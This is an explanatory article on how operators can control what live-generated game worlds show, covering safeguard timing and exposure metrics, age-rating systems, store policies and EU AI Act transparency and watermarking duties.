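# Content control in game worlds that a neural model generates live

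## How a neural model renders a world live

A video game draws a new picture many times a second and changes it in response to the player. In a conventional game, a program called an engine assembles each picture from authored assets: the models, textures, sounds, scripts and levels made before the game's release. A world model produces pictures without these assets. Researchers use the term in several senses, but for games it means a neural network that generates the next images of an interactive scene, and sometimes the sound, from what came before and what the player does.

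The difference matters to anyone who has to certify what a game contains. A reviewer can inspect a conventional game's files. Players will combine the contents in ways the developers never planned, but the publisher can still list those contents, and a game that ships without any image of blood is unlikely to show much blood. The scenes a world model can draw are instead encoded across the numerical weights that training produced, and nobody knows how to extract a list of possible scenes from those weights.

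An engine also keeps explicit records of the world state, such as whether a door is open or how much health a guard has lost. In a world that exists only as generated video, a door is open to the extent that recent frames show it open. Some developers keep such facts in ordinary software beside the image generator. Without that software, an operator has no record to consult or lock.

### One step of generation

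Older text-to-video generators take one instruction and return a whole clip. An interactive world model takes a new instruction at every step. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey of the field, write this as

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next picture, $a_t$ is the player's current action, $c_t$ is any further condition such as a line of text or a reference image, and $H_t$ is the history of all earlier pictures, actions and conditions. The sign $\sim$ means that the model, with weights $\phi$, draws the next picture at random from a range of likely ones. Two players who make identical moves can therefore see different things. Nothing in the formula stands for the world state. The survey's general definition of a world model does include a state $s_t$ and a rule for passing from one state to the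 next; in the video version the history of pictures has to do that work.

Full-size images are too large for a model to process quickly, so most current systems work on latents, which are much smaller arrays of numbers. An encoder compresses images into latents, the generator works on these, and a decoder turns the result into frames. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it over several passes until a clean latent remains. An ordinary video diffusion model removes the noise from all the frames of a clip together, and each frame depends on both earlier and later ones, so no frame is ready until the last pass ends. Live generation needs a causal model, in which each frame depends only on the past. It can finish a short run of frames, called a chunk, and show it before starting the next.

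Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, write one step of a causal generator as

$$(z_t, S_t) = G_\theta(\epsilon_t, c, S_{t-1})$$

With a player at the controls, the step runs like this:

1. The player presses a key, moves the mouse or types some text. The system converts the input into the conditioning $c$.
2. The model takes fresh noise $\epsilon_t$ and denoises it while reading $c$ and the cached state $S_{t-1}$, the stored record of earlier chunks. This produces $z_t$, the latent for the new chunk.
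3. The decoder turns $z_t$ into frames.
4. The screen shows the frames.
5. The cache, now $S_t$, includes the new chunk, and the next step reads from it.

Self-Forcing, the generator that Cao and colleagues used for most of their experiments, takes text and no key presses, so it is a stand-in for a game and not a game itself. The loop is otherwise the same. Each of its steps yields three latent frames, which the decoder expands into twelve visible ones. (The first chunk comes out shorter, at nine, which is why seven chunks make 81 frames and 21 chunks make 249.)

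### The time budget

Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, runs at 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025), which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Denoising, decoding and any inspection have to keep up with that pace on average, or the picture stutters. A checker that needs 50 milliseconds a frame falls behind almost immediately unless it skips frames, runs as several copies in parallel or delays the picture.

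Generating frames in chunks gives the model more time for each computation but makes the controls less responsive. Self-Forcing plays at 16 frames a second, so a 12-frame chunk lasts 0.75 seconds. A key press that arrives just after the model starts a chunk cannot take effect until the next one.

How close a system comes to real time depends heavily on the hardware. Cao and colleagues describe Self-Forcing as streaming in real time on one graphics processor, but when they timed it, a chunk took 996 milliseconds to denoise, 249 for a further pass over the context and 629 to decode. The total was 1.87 seconds for 0.75 seconds of video. A seven-chunk clip that plays in about five seconds took 13.1 seconds to generate. To find out whether a safeguard fits into the loop, an operator has to time both the safeguard and the generator on the hardware that will serve players, because a safeguard that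 adds relatively little time to a slow generator may be the bottleneck with a fast one.

### From one game to any scene

Real-time generation of this kind became practical in 2024. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan et al., 2024) presented GameNGen, which let people play the shooter DOOM with a neural network in place of the engine. The team first trained an agent to play the real game and recorded its sessions. They then trained a diffusion model on the recordings to produce the next frame from past frames and actions. The model ran at 20 frames a second on a single TPU, a Google AI chip. People did only slightly better than chance at telling short clips of the real game from clips of the simulation, even when the simulation had been running continuously for five minutes. GameNGen was an easy case for content control because its gameplay came from one existing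 game that anyone could inspect.

Later that year, the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that the public could try in a browser. It generated each frame from the previous one and had very little memory. The software developer Willison (2024) noticed that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make the model replace the world with a new one. He also described Genie 2, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024. It could turn any image into an explorable scene and kept track of at least some parts of the world, but the public could not use it.

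Genie 3 combined open-ended subject matter with real-time play. A user describes a scene in text and then moves through it at 720p. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory extends back up to one minute, so trees beside a building are still there when the player looks away and looks back. They contrast this with methods that first build an explicit 3D model of the scene, whereas Genie 3 creates its world frame by frame without one. Genie 3 also introduced "promptable world events", text that a user enters during play to change the weather or add new objects and characters.

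Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in January 2026 through a web application. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) explains that the user writes a prompt or uploads images, previews a still picture of the world, adjusts it and then steps inside. Sessions stopped at 60 seconds, and the first version left out promptable events. The launch version was simpler to supervise than the underlying model, because all the text arrived before play began and the preview picture could be checked. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update gave Genie 3 three-minute sessions and real-time events.

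The same update brought in Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) had announced in *Genie 4* on 27 October. Google first gave the model to trusted testers, then opened it to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to outside developers a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). From then on, other companies could build products on a general world model and would be responsible for what it generated.

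Genie 4 gives an operator more to monitor. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, a user can describe landscapes and events while the world is running, move the camera, add characters or change the weather. The model generates sound along with the picture, and characters "can speak directly with you". Other models in Google's Gemini family interpret the user's prompts and plan how events should unfold. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a Gemini model that breaks a request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as it appears and revises the steps if the user intervenes. The world model may therefore receive some instructions that no player typed, and a filter on the player's text box would miss them.

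Reports differ on how long a Genie 4 session can run. Gangwar writes that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, while Google DeepMind gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction. The developer's figure is safer for planning. Google DeepMind also warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably as a simulation runs longer or after several complex edits.

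### Why control is hard

Moderation of generated video was designed around finished files. Cao and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a text filter checks the request, the generator makes the whole clip, and a moderator reviews the result before publication. In a live world, the clip is complete only when the session ends, and a recording of that session is poor evidence about the next one. A player who chooses among just five inputs once a second for one minute can produce roughly $10^{42}$ possible sequences, before counting live text edits or the fresh noise at every step. Conventional games also have astronomically many play-throughs, but all of them draw on assets that somebody could have reviewed. Project Genie's preview picture helps a reviewer check the opening moment but shows little about the places a player might go next, because the model has not generated them yet.

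Nobody can take back a frame that a player has seen. When a system generates a single image, a moderator can reject it before the user sees it. Cao and colleagues point out that a streamed chunk leaves no time for this check, because the system releases it as soon as the decoder finishes. An operator can make time by delaying the stream, as television stations do with live broadcasts, but in a game the delay also postpones the effect of each key press.

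Harm can also lie in the order of the frames. Examples from Cao and colleagues include someone climbing over a railing, a crowd closing in on one person, and a hand moving toward a stove. Any one of these frames is unremarkable as a still. A common kind of moderator scores sampled frames one at a time and takes the average or maximum of the scores. Neither result changes if the frames are shuffled, so such a moderator can't distinguish a dangerous sequence from the same frames in a meaningless order. The problem applies equally to rules of behaviour, because whether a character is defending himself or attacking someone who has surrendered depends on what happened a few seconds earlier.

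Once a harmful chunk has entered the cached state, it biases later chunks toward it, and Cao and colleagues conclude that changing the text at that point doesn't remove the harm. In their formula, the same step produces the new cache $S_t$ and the latent $z_t$, before the decoder has produced any frames, so a system that keeps a harmful chunk off the screen may still hold it in the cache and build the next chunk on it. This problem gets worse as models become more consistent. In Oasis, a player could get rid of a gruesome scene by looking at the sky, but in a model with a minute of visual memory, the scene is likely to be there when the player turns back.

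### Exposure and the false alarm rate

For finished videos, researchers usually report the share of harmful requests that get through. That figure says little about a live stream, where a safeguard that acts after half a second and one that acts after a minute both count as having caught the harm. Cao and colleagues measure exposure instead: the number of harmful frames a viewer is shown before the safeguard acts. For a stream of $N$ chunks,

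$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t$$

where $\nu$ is the first harmful chunk, $\tau$ is the chunk at which the safeguard stops the stream, and $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$. If the safeguard never acts, $\tau$ is $N+1$ and the sum runs to the end.

If a stream of seven twelve-frame chunks turns harmful in its third chunk and stays that way, a safeguard that blocks the fifth chunk has already let through the third and fourth. The exposure is 24 frames, or 1.5 seconds at 16 frames a second. It would be zero if the safeguard blocked the third chunk before it reached the screen, and 60 frames with no safeguard. The undefended generator in the study averaged 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 on requests meant to produce harm. Some evaluations use a looser count that includes every frame after the harm begins, whether or not that frame is harmful. This count gives higher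 numbers, so two exposure figures are comparable only if both use the same count.

A safeguard that stops every stream immediately has zero exposure, but it also makes the game unplayable. Exposure should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless streams that the safeguard interrupts. Because this rate counts whole streams rather than frames or chunks, longer sessions give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm. In a three-minute session with chunks of 0.75 seconds, a checker makes 240 decisions. If it wrongly stops one harmless chunk in a thousand and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 21% of harmless sessions.

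Both measures depend on who or what decides that a frame is harmful. Cao and colleagues used an automatic labeller, and even an ideal safeguard that stopped each stream where the labeller first marked harm would have interrupted 3.1% of their benign streams. An operator with a stricter policy or a younger audience would get different numbers from the same footage. Exposure also gives every harmful frame the same weight, so two seconds of mild swordplay count as much as two seconds of torture. It covers only pictures, so if a Genie 4 character says something abusive over a harmless view, the exposure is zero. An operator whose characters talk will need a separate measure for speech.

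## Age ratings for a world with no fixed content

Counting harmful frames requires first deciding what is harmful, and for whom. For games, that decision is usually an age rating. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry founded in 1994, rates games for North America. Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) sorts them into five age categories: 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18. It is the main system in 38 countries, according to the law firm RPC's briefing *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* (2026). Both belong to the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), whose online questionnaire covers games sold as downloads. ESRB ratings are formally voluntary, but every console maker requires one, according to ESRB's *Ratings*.

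### How a game gets its rating

ESRB rates a boxed game from a questionnaire and a video. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher fills in the questionnaire, which covers violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant content, as well as context, such as what the game rewards and how much the player controls. The video shows typical play and story scenes and must include the most extreme content. The publisher must also disclose locked material that players can't reach if it affects the rating.

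At least three raters watch the video but do not play the game. In *Part 6* of an oral history of ESRB, two of its managers describe the next steps (Harris, 2020). Each rater writes down a rating alone, so that nobody just follows the group, and then the raters discuss their ratings. A specialist compares their recommendation with earlier decisions on similar games. If raters want "Mature" for a Second World War shooter with little blood, and ESRB has given such games "Teen" for twelve years, they have to explain the difference. The publisher can accept the result or change the game and start again. After a boxed game comes out, staff usually play it for four or five hours to check the publisher's declaration, and ESRB can fine the publisher up to $1 million for leaving something out of it.

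PEGI's examiners play the games they rate. The publisher's declaration produces a provisional rating, which an examiner at the Games Rating Authority in Britain or NICAM in the Netherlands then checks against footage and a test version. In TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games*, the British authority's head, Ian Rice, explains that examiners get about a day with the game, often with cheats that let them jump to any part of it. Footage isn't enough because developers play their own games too well, and Rice wants to know what happens "when you shoot the hostage that you're not supposed to".

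A game's age rating depends on written criteria, which change. Realistic violence against a human used to require a 16 rating. After the authority consulted parents, PEGI began to accept it at 12, typically in fantasy settings, provided that there is no blood, obvious pain or detail of injury. *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor* therefore received a 12, although its predecessor had a 16.

Under PEGI's Code of Conduct, the penalty for failing to declare content that would have raised the rating depends on how the omission happened. A publisher that omitted significant content deliberately or through gross negligence is fined €100,000 to €250,000 for a first breach and €500,000 for a third. The fine for ordinary negligence is €5,000 to €20,000 for a first breach. In either case, PEGI can order the product off the market or have every copy relabelled.

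Download shops handle too many games for this procedure. PEGI used to issue about 1,500 licences a year and now issues that many a day, according to the minutes in Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). Developers fill in the IARC questionnaire when they upload a game to a participating shop, and software applies each board's rules to the answers. IARC's *FAQs* confirm that the ratings appear immediately and that no board reviews the game before release. Boards check some games afterwards and correct mistakes through the shops. Rice's staff choose which games to check mainly by download numbers and keyword searches.

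### The declaration assumes fixed content

All three procedures start with the publisher's declaration, and the later checks mostly test whether it was complete. A PEGI examiner says in AskAboutGames' *How Video Games Get Their PEGI Ratings* that this is because games can be very large, nobody can play through every element, and the developer is best placed to know what is there. Developers of open-world games must also disclose everything that could affect the rating, and examiners use footage and developer menus to see the parts they don't play, according to AskAboutGames' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits*.

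The operator of a general world model can't make that declaration, because it doesn't know all the content the model can generate. One IARC question is whether the game shows any blood. An honest operator could answer only that the model can generate blood and that safeguards usually prevent it. A video of the most extreme content would show only the most extreme content the team had produced so far. Examiners can't reach the rest through a developer menu, and they may not be able to reproduce even a scene they have already found. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* warns users that regenerating a world from the same prompts can give different results.

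Updates create a similar problem. PEGI's code requires publishers to submit changes that affect a rating. South Korea requires a report within 24 hours of any update to a rated game, and KOCCA's *Democratic Party's Kim Yoon-deok Proposes Amendment to Delegate Game Rating System* puts the number at more than 3,000 a year, about 10% of which lead to a new rating. The developer of an ordinary game can list what an update added, but retraining a world model may slightly change every scene, including ones nobody has tried.

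It is also unclear how PEGI's penalties would apply. The code defines negligence as assessing a game but failing, through error or omission, to take significant content into account. That plainly covers a studio that forgot about a torture scene in its own files. It is less clear whether it covers an operator that tested for months without seeing such a scene, only for the model to generate one later.

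### What boards do about content they cannot see

Rating bodies have dealt with unpredictable content before, in games where players talk to each other or build things. PEGI's code excludes player-made content and player communication from the rating. It instead requires the publisher to ban harmful content in its terms of service, give players an easy way to report it, and remove it quickly.

Since 2013, ESRB ratings have included notices called Interactive Elements, such as "Users Interact", which appear beside the age category and don't affect it. IARC issues the same kind of notice for in-game purchases, location sharing and internet access. Parents can learn from a notice that unrated material may appear, but not how bad it might be or how often it comes up.

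A third method is to rate each player-made world separately. In *IARC Questionnaire Available Now!*, Epic Games told Fortnite creators to complete the IARC questionnaire for every island they publish, and Roblox is due to adopt the system too. The method scales well, since PEGI (2026) puts the number of games on such platforms at several million. But a moderator can visit an island because its creator has already built it, whereas a world generated live has no fixed content to check.

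None of these methods fits a generated world well. PEGI's exclusion covers content "generated by players". That nearly describes a world that a player creates with a prompt and shares, but not the scene a player finds by walking around a corner, because the operator's model generated that scene. If PEGI applied the exclusion anyway, the rating would cover almost nothing that the player sees.

PEGI's newest criteria offer a better precedent. Since 1 June 2026 its examiners have assessed new games for "interactive risks" as well as content:

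| Feature | Minimum PEGI rating |
|---|---|
| Time-limited or quantity-limited offers | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| NFTs or other blockchain mechanisms | 18 |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16, in some cases 18 |
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Loss of content or progress for not returning | 12 |
| Communication with no blocking or reporting | 18 |

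The criteria are reaching download shops gradually through a new version of the IARC questionnaire. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reports that in October the British authority also began to re-rate existing download-only games with paid random items, including the EA Sports FC series and *Pokémon Go*, which moved to 16.

The evidence behind the thresholds varies. According to minutes published by Better Internet for Kids, academics told PEGI that no hard evidence showed that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI still chose 16. The rule on lost progress rests on the view that younger children don't understand being punished for staying away. For generated worlds, the last row of the table matters most, because its rating depends on whether a safeguard exists. PEGI's director general, Dirk Bosmans, called that rule "a line in the sand" in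 PC Gamer's *Europe's game rating agency takes aim at in-app purchases, loot boxes* and expected few games to cross it.

ESRB decided not to let features such as spending and online chat change a game's age category. It told PC Gamer that its categories depend on a game's content and the context in which players meet it. Its research found that parents want notice of those features but might be confused if they affected the category. As a result, a football game with card packs and no objectionable content can be "E for Everyone" in America and 16 under PEGI. TechSpot reports that Germany's board, USK, rated the same series 12 under rules it introduced in 2023. ESRB's principle would still cover whatever a world model draws, since that is content, but it leaves less room to lower a rating on the grounds that the operator has good filters.

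PEGI's code, its 2026 criteria and the minutes of its June briefing contain no rule on content that a model generates during play, and neither do the procedures that ESRB and IARC publish. The IARC questionnaire, which developers can open only through a storefront, might contain one.

Apple, which runs its own rating system outside PEGI, comes closest to a rule for generated content. Its *Age ratings values and definitions* assigns an 18+ rating to virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". According to 9to5Mac, Apple has also told developers to count AI assistants and chatbots when they estimate how often sensitive content appears. Generated content therefore counts toward an Apple rating, but developers still have to work out how often the sensitive material will appear.

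### Four ways to rate a generated world

A board could rate the worst content that the system can produce. This is closest to current practice, since ESRB bases its decision on the most extreme content in a game. It suits a narrow model such as GameNGen, which learned from one shooter and probably can't draw much that the shooter lacks. The worst content from a general model may be too extreme for any rating. Rice recalls that the British authority refused a certificate to *Omega Labyrinth Z* because it sexualised a character who looked like a child, and PEGI has no category for a product that might draw such a scene on request. A strict version of this approach would keep every general world model off the market, however rarely it produced such content.

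Rating a tested sample avoids that result. Examiners would play for a fixed time, or watch recorded sessions, and rate what they saw. This measures what players are likely to encounter, and boards already have the staff and practices for it. But a day of play is too short to measure rare events reliably. If a model produces unacceptable content at random, on average once every ten hours, a tester who plays for five hours has about a 61% chance of seeing none. A credible sample would have to be far larger and mostly automated, and the operator would have to repeat the test after each change to the model.

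The 2026 criteria point toward rating the safeguards. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that a game with time-limited offers drops from a 12 rating to a 7 if a parent has to switch spending on, which gives developers a reason to make the game safer. The incentive has been weak so far, since USK saw one game use its version of this rule in two years. A gore filter is also harder to check than a spending switch. An examiner can confirm in a minute that spending is off, but a filter catches some scenes and misses others, so an examiner can't judge it until someone measures how often it fails.

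Google limits Project Genie to account holders who are at least 18 and subscribe to AI Ultra, its premium plan. The age limit is quick to apply and spares the company from deciding what a 12-year-old may see, but it doesn't replace a content policy. Google still prohibits users from knowingly generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate content, warns that it may refuse some requests, and provides a button for reporting a clip. These measures would have to work even if every user were an adult. The age limit also excludes teenagers, who are a large part of the audience for games, and it depends entirely on the age check.

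The best arrangement would probably combine these methods. A general world model would start with an 18 rating, and an operator could earn a lower one by showing, on a large sample of play, that its safeguards keep the rate of violations below a published limit. Rating the worst case would remain the right method for narrow models and for the few kinds of content that no age group should see.

### Turning a "12" into a specification

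PEGI wrote its criteria for human examiners. "No obvious pain" is clear enough to someone watching a game for a day, but software that judges a new chunk every 0.75 seconds needs something more exact. Apple's definitions are somewhat more exact because they combine type and frequency, though Apple doesn't give numbers for "infrequent" or "frequent". At 9+, an app may contain infrequent cartoon violence. At 13+, cartoon violence may be frequent and realistic violence infrequent, and at 18+, realistic violence may be frequent too.

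Suppose that an operator wants to run a generated fantasy adventure at PEGI 12. It could start by dividing violence into levels:

| Level | What the player sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | No violence |
| 1 | Cartoon or magical fighting without injury |
| 2 | Realistic fighting between people, without blood, obvious pain or injury |
| 3 | Blood, obvious pain or visible injury |
| 4 | Torture, dismemberment, or violence against defenceless people |
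| 5 | Anything the operator bans at every age, such as sexual violence against a child |

Level 2 follows the rule that Rice describes for a 12. Level 4 draws on the account of PEGI 18 in AskAboutGames' *PEGI Ratings*, which includes torture and attacks on vulnerable characters. The operator then adds context rules, because the same picture can belong to different levels:

- A blow against someone who has surrendered, is tied up or is a child counts as level 4, even without blood. The checker has to consider at least the previous ten seconds.
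- Level 2 fighting in a realistic present-day setting counts as level 3, since PEGI's relaxation mostly concerns fantasy.
- A wound or a body counts at the level of the act that caused it, so turning the camera away during the blow doesn't help.

Once the levels are defined, the settings for each age band fit in a short table. The numbers are examples, and none comes from a rating body. Frame counts assume 16 frames a second.

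| Age band | Highest level allowed | Time at that level | Tolerated incidents above it | Longest exposure per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5 minutes an hour | 1 in 10,000 hours | 12 frames (0.75 s) |
| 12 | 2 | 10 minutes an hour | 1 in 1,000 hours | 24 frames (1.5 s) |
| 16 | 3 | 10 minutes an hour | 1 in 1,000 hours | 24 frames (1.5 s) |
| 18 | 4 | No limit | None | 0 frames |

The third column limits permitted content and replaces the word "infrequent". The fourth allows for mistakes. An incident begins when a frame above the permitted level reaches the screen, and one that lasts longer than the limit in the last column breaches the specification even if the hourly rate is acceptable. The operator counts an incident two or more levels above the limit as ten incidents, so that severe mistakes weigh more than minor ones. Level 5 has no tolerated rate in any band. No safeguard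 can guarantee that level 5 content will never appear, but the operator shouldn't plan for any of it and should investigate every case.

Suppose a player's knights fight a group of bandits in the 12 setting, which is level 2 violence and uses up some of the ten minutes. One bandit drops his sword and kneels, and the player hits him again. There is still no blood, and any single frame would pass as level 2, but the first context rule makes the blow level 4. The system has 24 frames to stop it, and the incident counts as ten. The scene could continue in the 18 setting, but in the 7 setting the first realistic sword blow would already have been an incident.

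Even a limit of one incident per 1,000 hours of play allows 100 incidents a day if customers play for 100,000 hours a day. An operator might do better to decide how many daily incidents it could defend in public and calculate the rate from that. Showing that a system meets the rate requires statistical testing, and the result depends heavily on whether the test players are trying to cause trouble.

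The specification also needs a limit on false alarms, say 2% of harmless one-hour sessions. An hour contains 4,800 chunks, so if errors are independent, the checker must wrongly stop no more than about four harmless chunks in a million. An operator that can't meet this limit will have to accept more interruptions or respond to doubtful chunks with something milder than a stop.

Fear, language, sex, drugs and gambling each need their own levels. Apple's 13+ band is a useful comparison for a 12 rating, since it permits frequent profanity and horror but only infrequent nudity or references to alcohol and drugs. For speech, the operator might allow characters five mild swear words an hour and treat a single slur as an incident.

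People should try out the rules before any software enforces them. ESRB's practice of having raters choose their ratings before discussing them works well here. If three people separately label the same hundred clips and disagree about twenty, the rules are worded too vaguely for a machine as well. The operator can decide the correct labels for those twenty, keep them as precedents and use them to test the software.

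### Establishing the player's age

Separate settings help only if the system applies the right one. Apple's examples of age checks include an age range that the device passes to the app, software that estimates age, and an official document such as a passport. An account check establishes the age of the person who opened the account, but a younger sibling may be playing.

Checks by people fail as well. The US Federal Trade Commission found that shops turn away 87% of under-17s who try to buy a game rated "Mature", according to ESRB, so about one in eight succeeds. A British shop assistant who sells a game to someone under age risks a £5,000 fine and six months in prison, according to Rice. The Star's *PEGI chief* (2026) reports that Bosmans has warned against treating age verification as a "silver bullet". PEGI would rather rely on parents. In its survey of 5,114 parents, 52% wanted the final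 say over what and how their child plays, and another 23% would accept an outside decision if they could override it. But among parents who knew PEGI's labels, only half said they always followed them.

Mistaking a child for an adult does much more harm than mistaking an adult for a child. The adult gets a tamer game and may be asked for a passport, which is annoying and carries a privacy risk. The child loses all the protection of the specification. A 12-year-old who plays for one hour in the 18 setting and sees ten minutes of violence above level 2 has seen as much of it as the 12 setting would allow in 400,000 hours of play. An operator may therefore gain less from an expensive improvement to the frame checker than from a slightly better age check.

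When the evidence of age is weak, it is safer to apply the younger setting and let a parent or a verified adult raise it. Similarly, under PEGI's rule on spending, a game gets the lower rating only if the restriction is on from the start.

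## What shops, platforms and laws require

Rating boards have not yet written rules for generated worlds, so an operator can choose most of its own age specification. Shops, platforms and governments give operators less freedom. Shops set their conditions by contract. Some of the law is new, and one part of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026 and another on 2 December.

### Steam

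Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, has an extra requirement for content generated during play. Developers fill in a questionnaire before Valve reviews a game, and Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content is anything the developer made with AI tools before release, and Valve reviews it like any other art, code or sound. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game runs. It falls under the same rules, including the developer's promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing, but the developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the AI from generating illegal content. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that a later rewording exempted tools that developers use behind the scenes but kept both categories.

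Valve's guardrail question covers only illegal content. Valve doesn't ask how often the guardrails fail, and it sets no minimum standard. A torture scene in a game for 12-year-olds may be legal, so it would come under a different part of the survey, where developers declare violence, sex and other mature content that players may encounter. The operator of a general world model will find that part as hard to answer as a rating board's questionnaire. Valve then checks the answers against the store page and the game files, but if the model runs on the operator's servers, those files contain almost none of what players will see.

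Valve sells games with explicit sexual content but won't accept them if AI generates that content live. It considers the legal risk and the risk to customers too great "at this time". Restricting the game to adults doesn't exempt it. Valve doesn't explain how it would treat a game that isn't meant to contain explicit scenes but generates one.

After release, Valve relies partly on players to find illegal content in live-generated games. Roberts's *Steam AI policy updated* describes the system that Valve introduced for reporting it. Valve's staff assess the reports and decide what to do. They may not be able to reproduce a generated scene, so the operator will need its own record of what happened.

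Valve's procedure for updates has a similar weakness. A developer whose game changes after approval has to summarise the changes, explain how a tester can reach the new content and ask Steam Support to reopen the survey. The operator of a retrained world model may be unable to summarise the changes.

### Roblox

Roblox hosts games that its users build for one another, and its rules depend on whose model a game uses. According to Roblox's *Games with Generative AI*, the company moderates all input to and output from its own AI tools and withholds anything that breaks its Community Standards. A creator who connects another company's model is responsible for what players see. The creator must keep the output within the game's maturity label and send all text through Roblox's chat service so that none bypasses the filters.

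Roblox also instructs its own models to produce content suitable for all ages whatever the game's label, a stricter standard than many of the games that use them follow. It makes an exception for weapons in games labelled for mild violence or above.

Roblox doesn't punish players when one of its own tools turns a harmless request into a harmful result. This rule is even more important in a live world than in a chatbot, because a player who opens a door hasn't asked for whatever the model draws behind it. An operator that suspended accounts based only on harmful frames would often punish players for the model's mistakes. Jailbreaks are difficult to judge because each request in a harmful series may look harmless.

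Roblox creators must declare an AI feature if players can trigger a response from it. Triggers include text, voice and avatar movement, so a world model would count even if players only moved their avatars. Declaring the feature doesn't raise the game's maturity label, but "extended" interaction does. Roblox restricts a game to adults if its main purpose is open-ended conversation with an AI character, or if the AI remembers a player's earlier sessions. A game in which a generated innkeeper recalls last week's conversation would be closed to children, even if everything the innkeeper said was suitable for them.

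### Telling players that the world is generated

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets transparency duties. Most of those relevant to games fall on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. A deployer uses such a system under their own authority for professional purposes. A studio that builds a game on another company's world model and sells it under its own name would very probably be a provider.

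A provider must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give AI-driven characters in a single-player game as an example of the exception. The exception applies only if nobody could think that another human was taking part, and if it is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones, that the characters are AI. The Commission treats realistic avatars and voices in virtual reality differently, because children and some adults may not recognise them as artificial.

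A multiplayer world with talking characters therefore needs a notice. A single-player world might not need one, but showing it on the loading screen is easier than arguing that the exception applies. The notice has to appear before the first interaction, and a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in some riskier cases, including systems that interact with children.

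Deployers have a separate duty to label deep fakes, which are AI-generated images, sounds or videos that could pass for authentic. The Commission says that fictitious forests and castles in video games are not deep fakes. A game scene that simulates a real person can be one, but the label may take a form that doesn't spoil the game. A scene also counts if it shows an invented person or place that could plausibly exist and the audience could be misled. A photorealistic street is therefore less clear-cut than a castle, particularly once someone posts a clip of it without saying where it came from.

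Private players have no labelling duty, even if they post deep fakes on social media. But the Commission regards an activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a paid streamer might count as a deployer.

### Watermarks and signed records

Providers must also mark generated images, video and sound so that software can recognise them as generated, and must make a means of detection available. The Commission excludes the results of simple data processing, such as "a rendered frame", so a game engine's pictures are exempt. It counts virtual reality as video, so the requirement covers the frames that a world model generates.

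One way to mark video is with a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that viewers can't see but a detector can find. Google's SynthID is an example. If the operator adds the pattern to every frame, it can remain in the picture when a player records the screen. Another way is to attach a signed provenance record to the file, stating that AI made or altered the content and, where possible, when. The digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the record since it was signed.

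An EU code of practice, published in June 2026, asks providers to mark most content with both a signed record and a watermark. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that neither is good enough alone. Software that edits or publishes a video may strip the record, and cropping, resizing or converting it may damage the watermark. The code doesn't name a technology for the signed record, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body, writes in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026) that only the C2PA standard meets the code's criteria.

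For a live world, a watermark is more useful than a signed record, because a signed record is easiest to attach to a finished file and ordinary play doesn't produce one. The operator can sign clips that players save through the game, but clips captured with a player's own screen recorder won't include the record.

In February 2026, Starling Lab, a joint initiative of Stanford University and the University of Southern California, criticised world generators for producing no signed records. The lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes a test in which Project Genie turned a photograph of migrant workers, taken by Dorothea Lange in the 1930s, into a walkable landscape that extended far beyond the picture's edges. Nothing showed which parts came from the photograph and which the model had invented, and the world had no C2PA record. The lab concluded that nothing in the file of a recorded walkthrough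 would help a viewer tell it from footage of a real place. The criticism of the missing record is fair, but the lab didn't discuss invisible watermarks, which a viewer would need a detector to find.

EU rules would address only part of this criticism. If a signed record follows the code, it states that AI generated or altered the content. The Commission doesn't require providers to keep a full history of the content, so the record doesn't have to show which parts of the landscape came from Lange.

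Some live games may not have to mark their frames at all. Under the Commission's guidelines, content generated in real time may be exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

- Players consume the content immediately, and nobody records, stores or distributes it.
- Marking it is not technically feasible.
- Players know that AI generated it.

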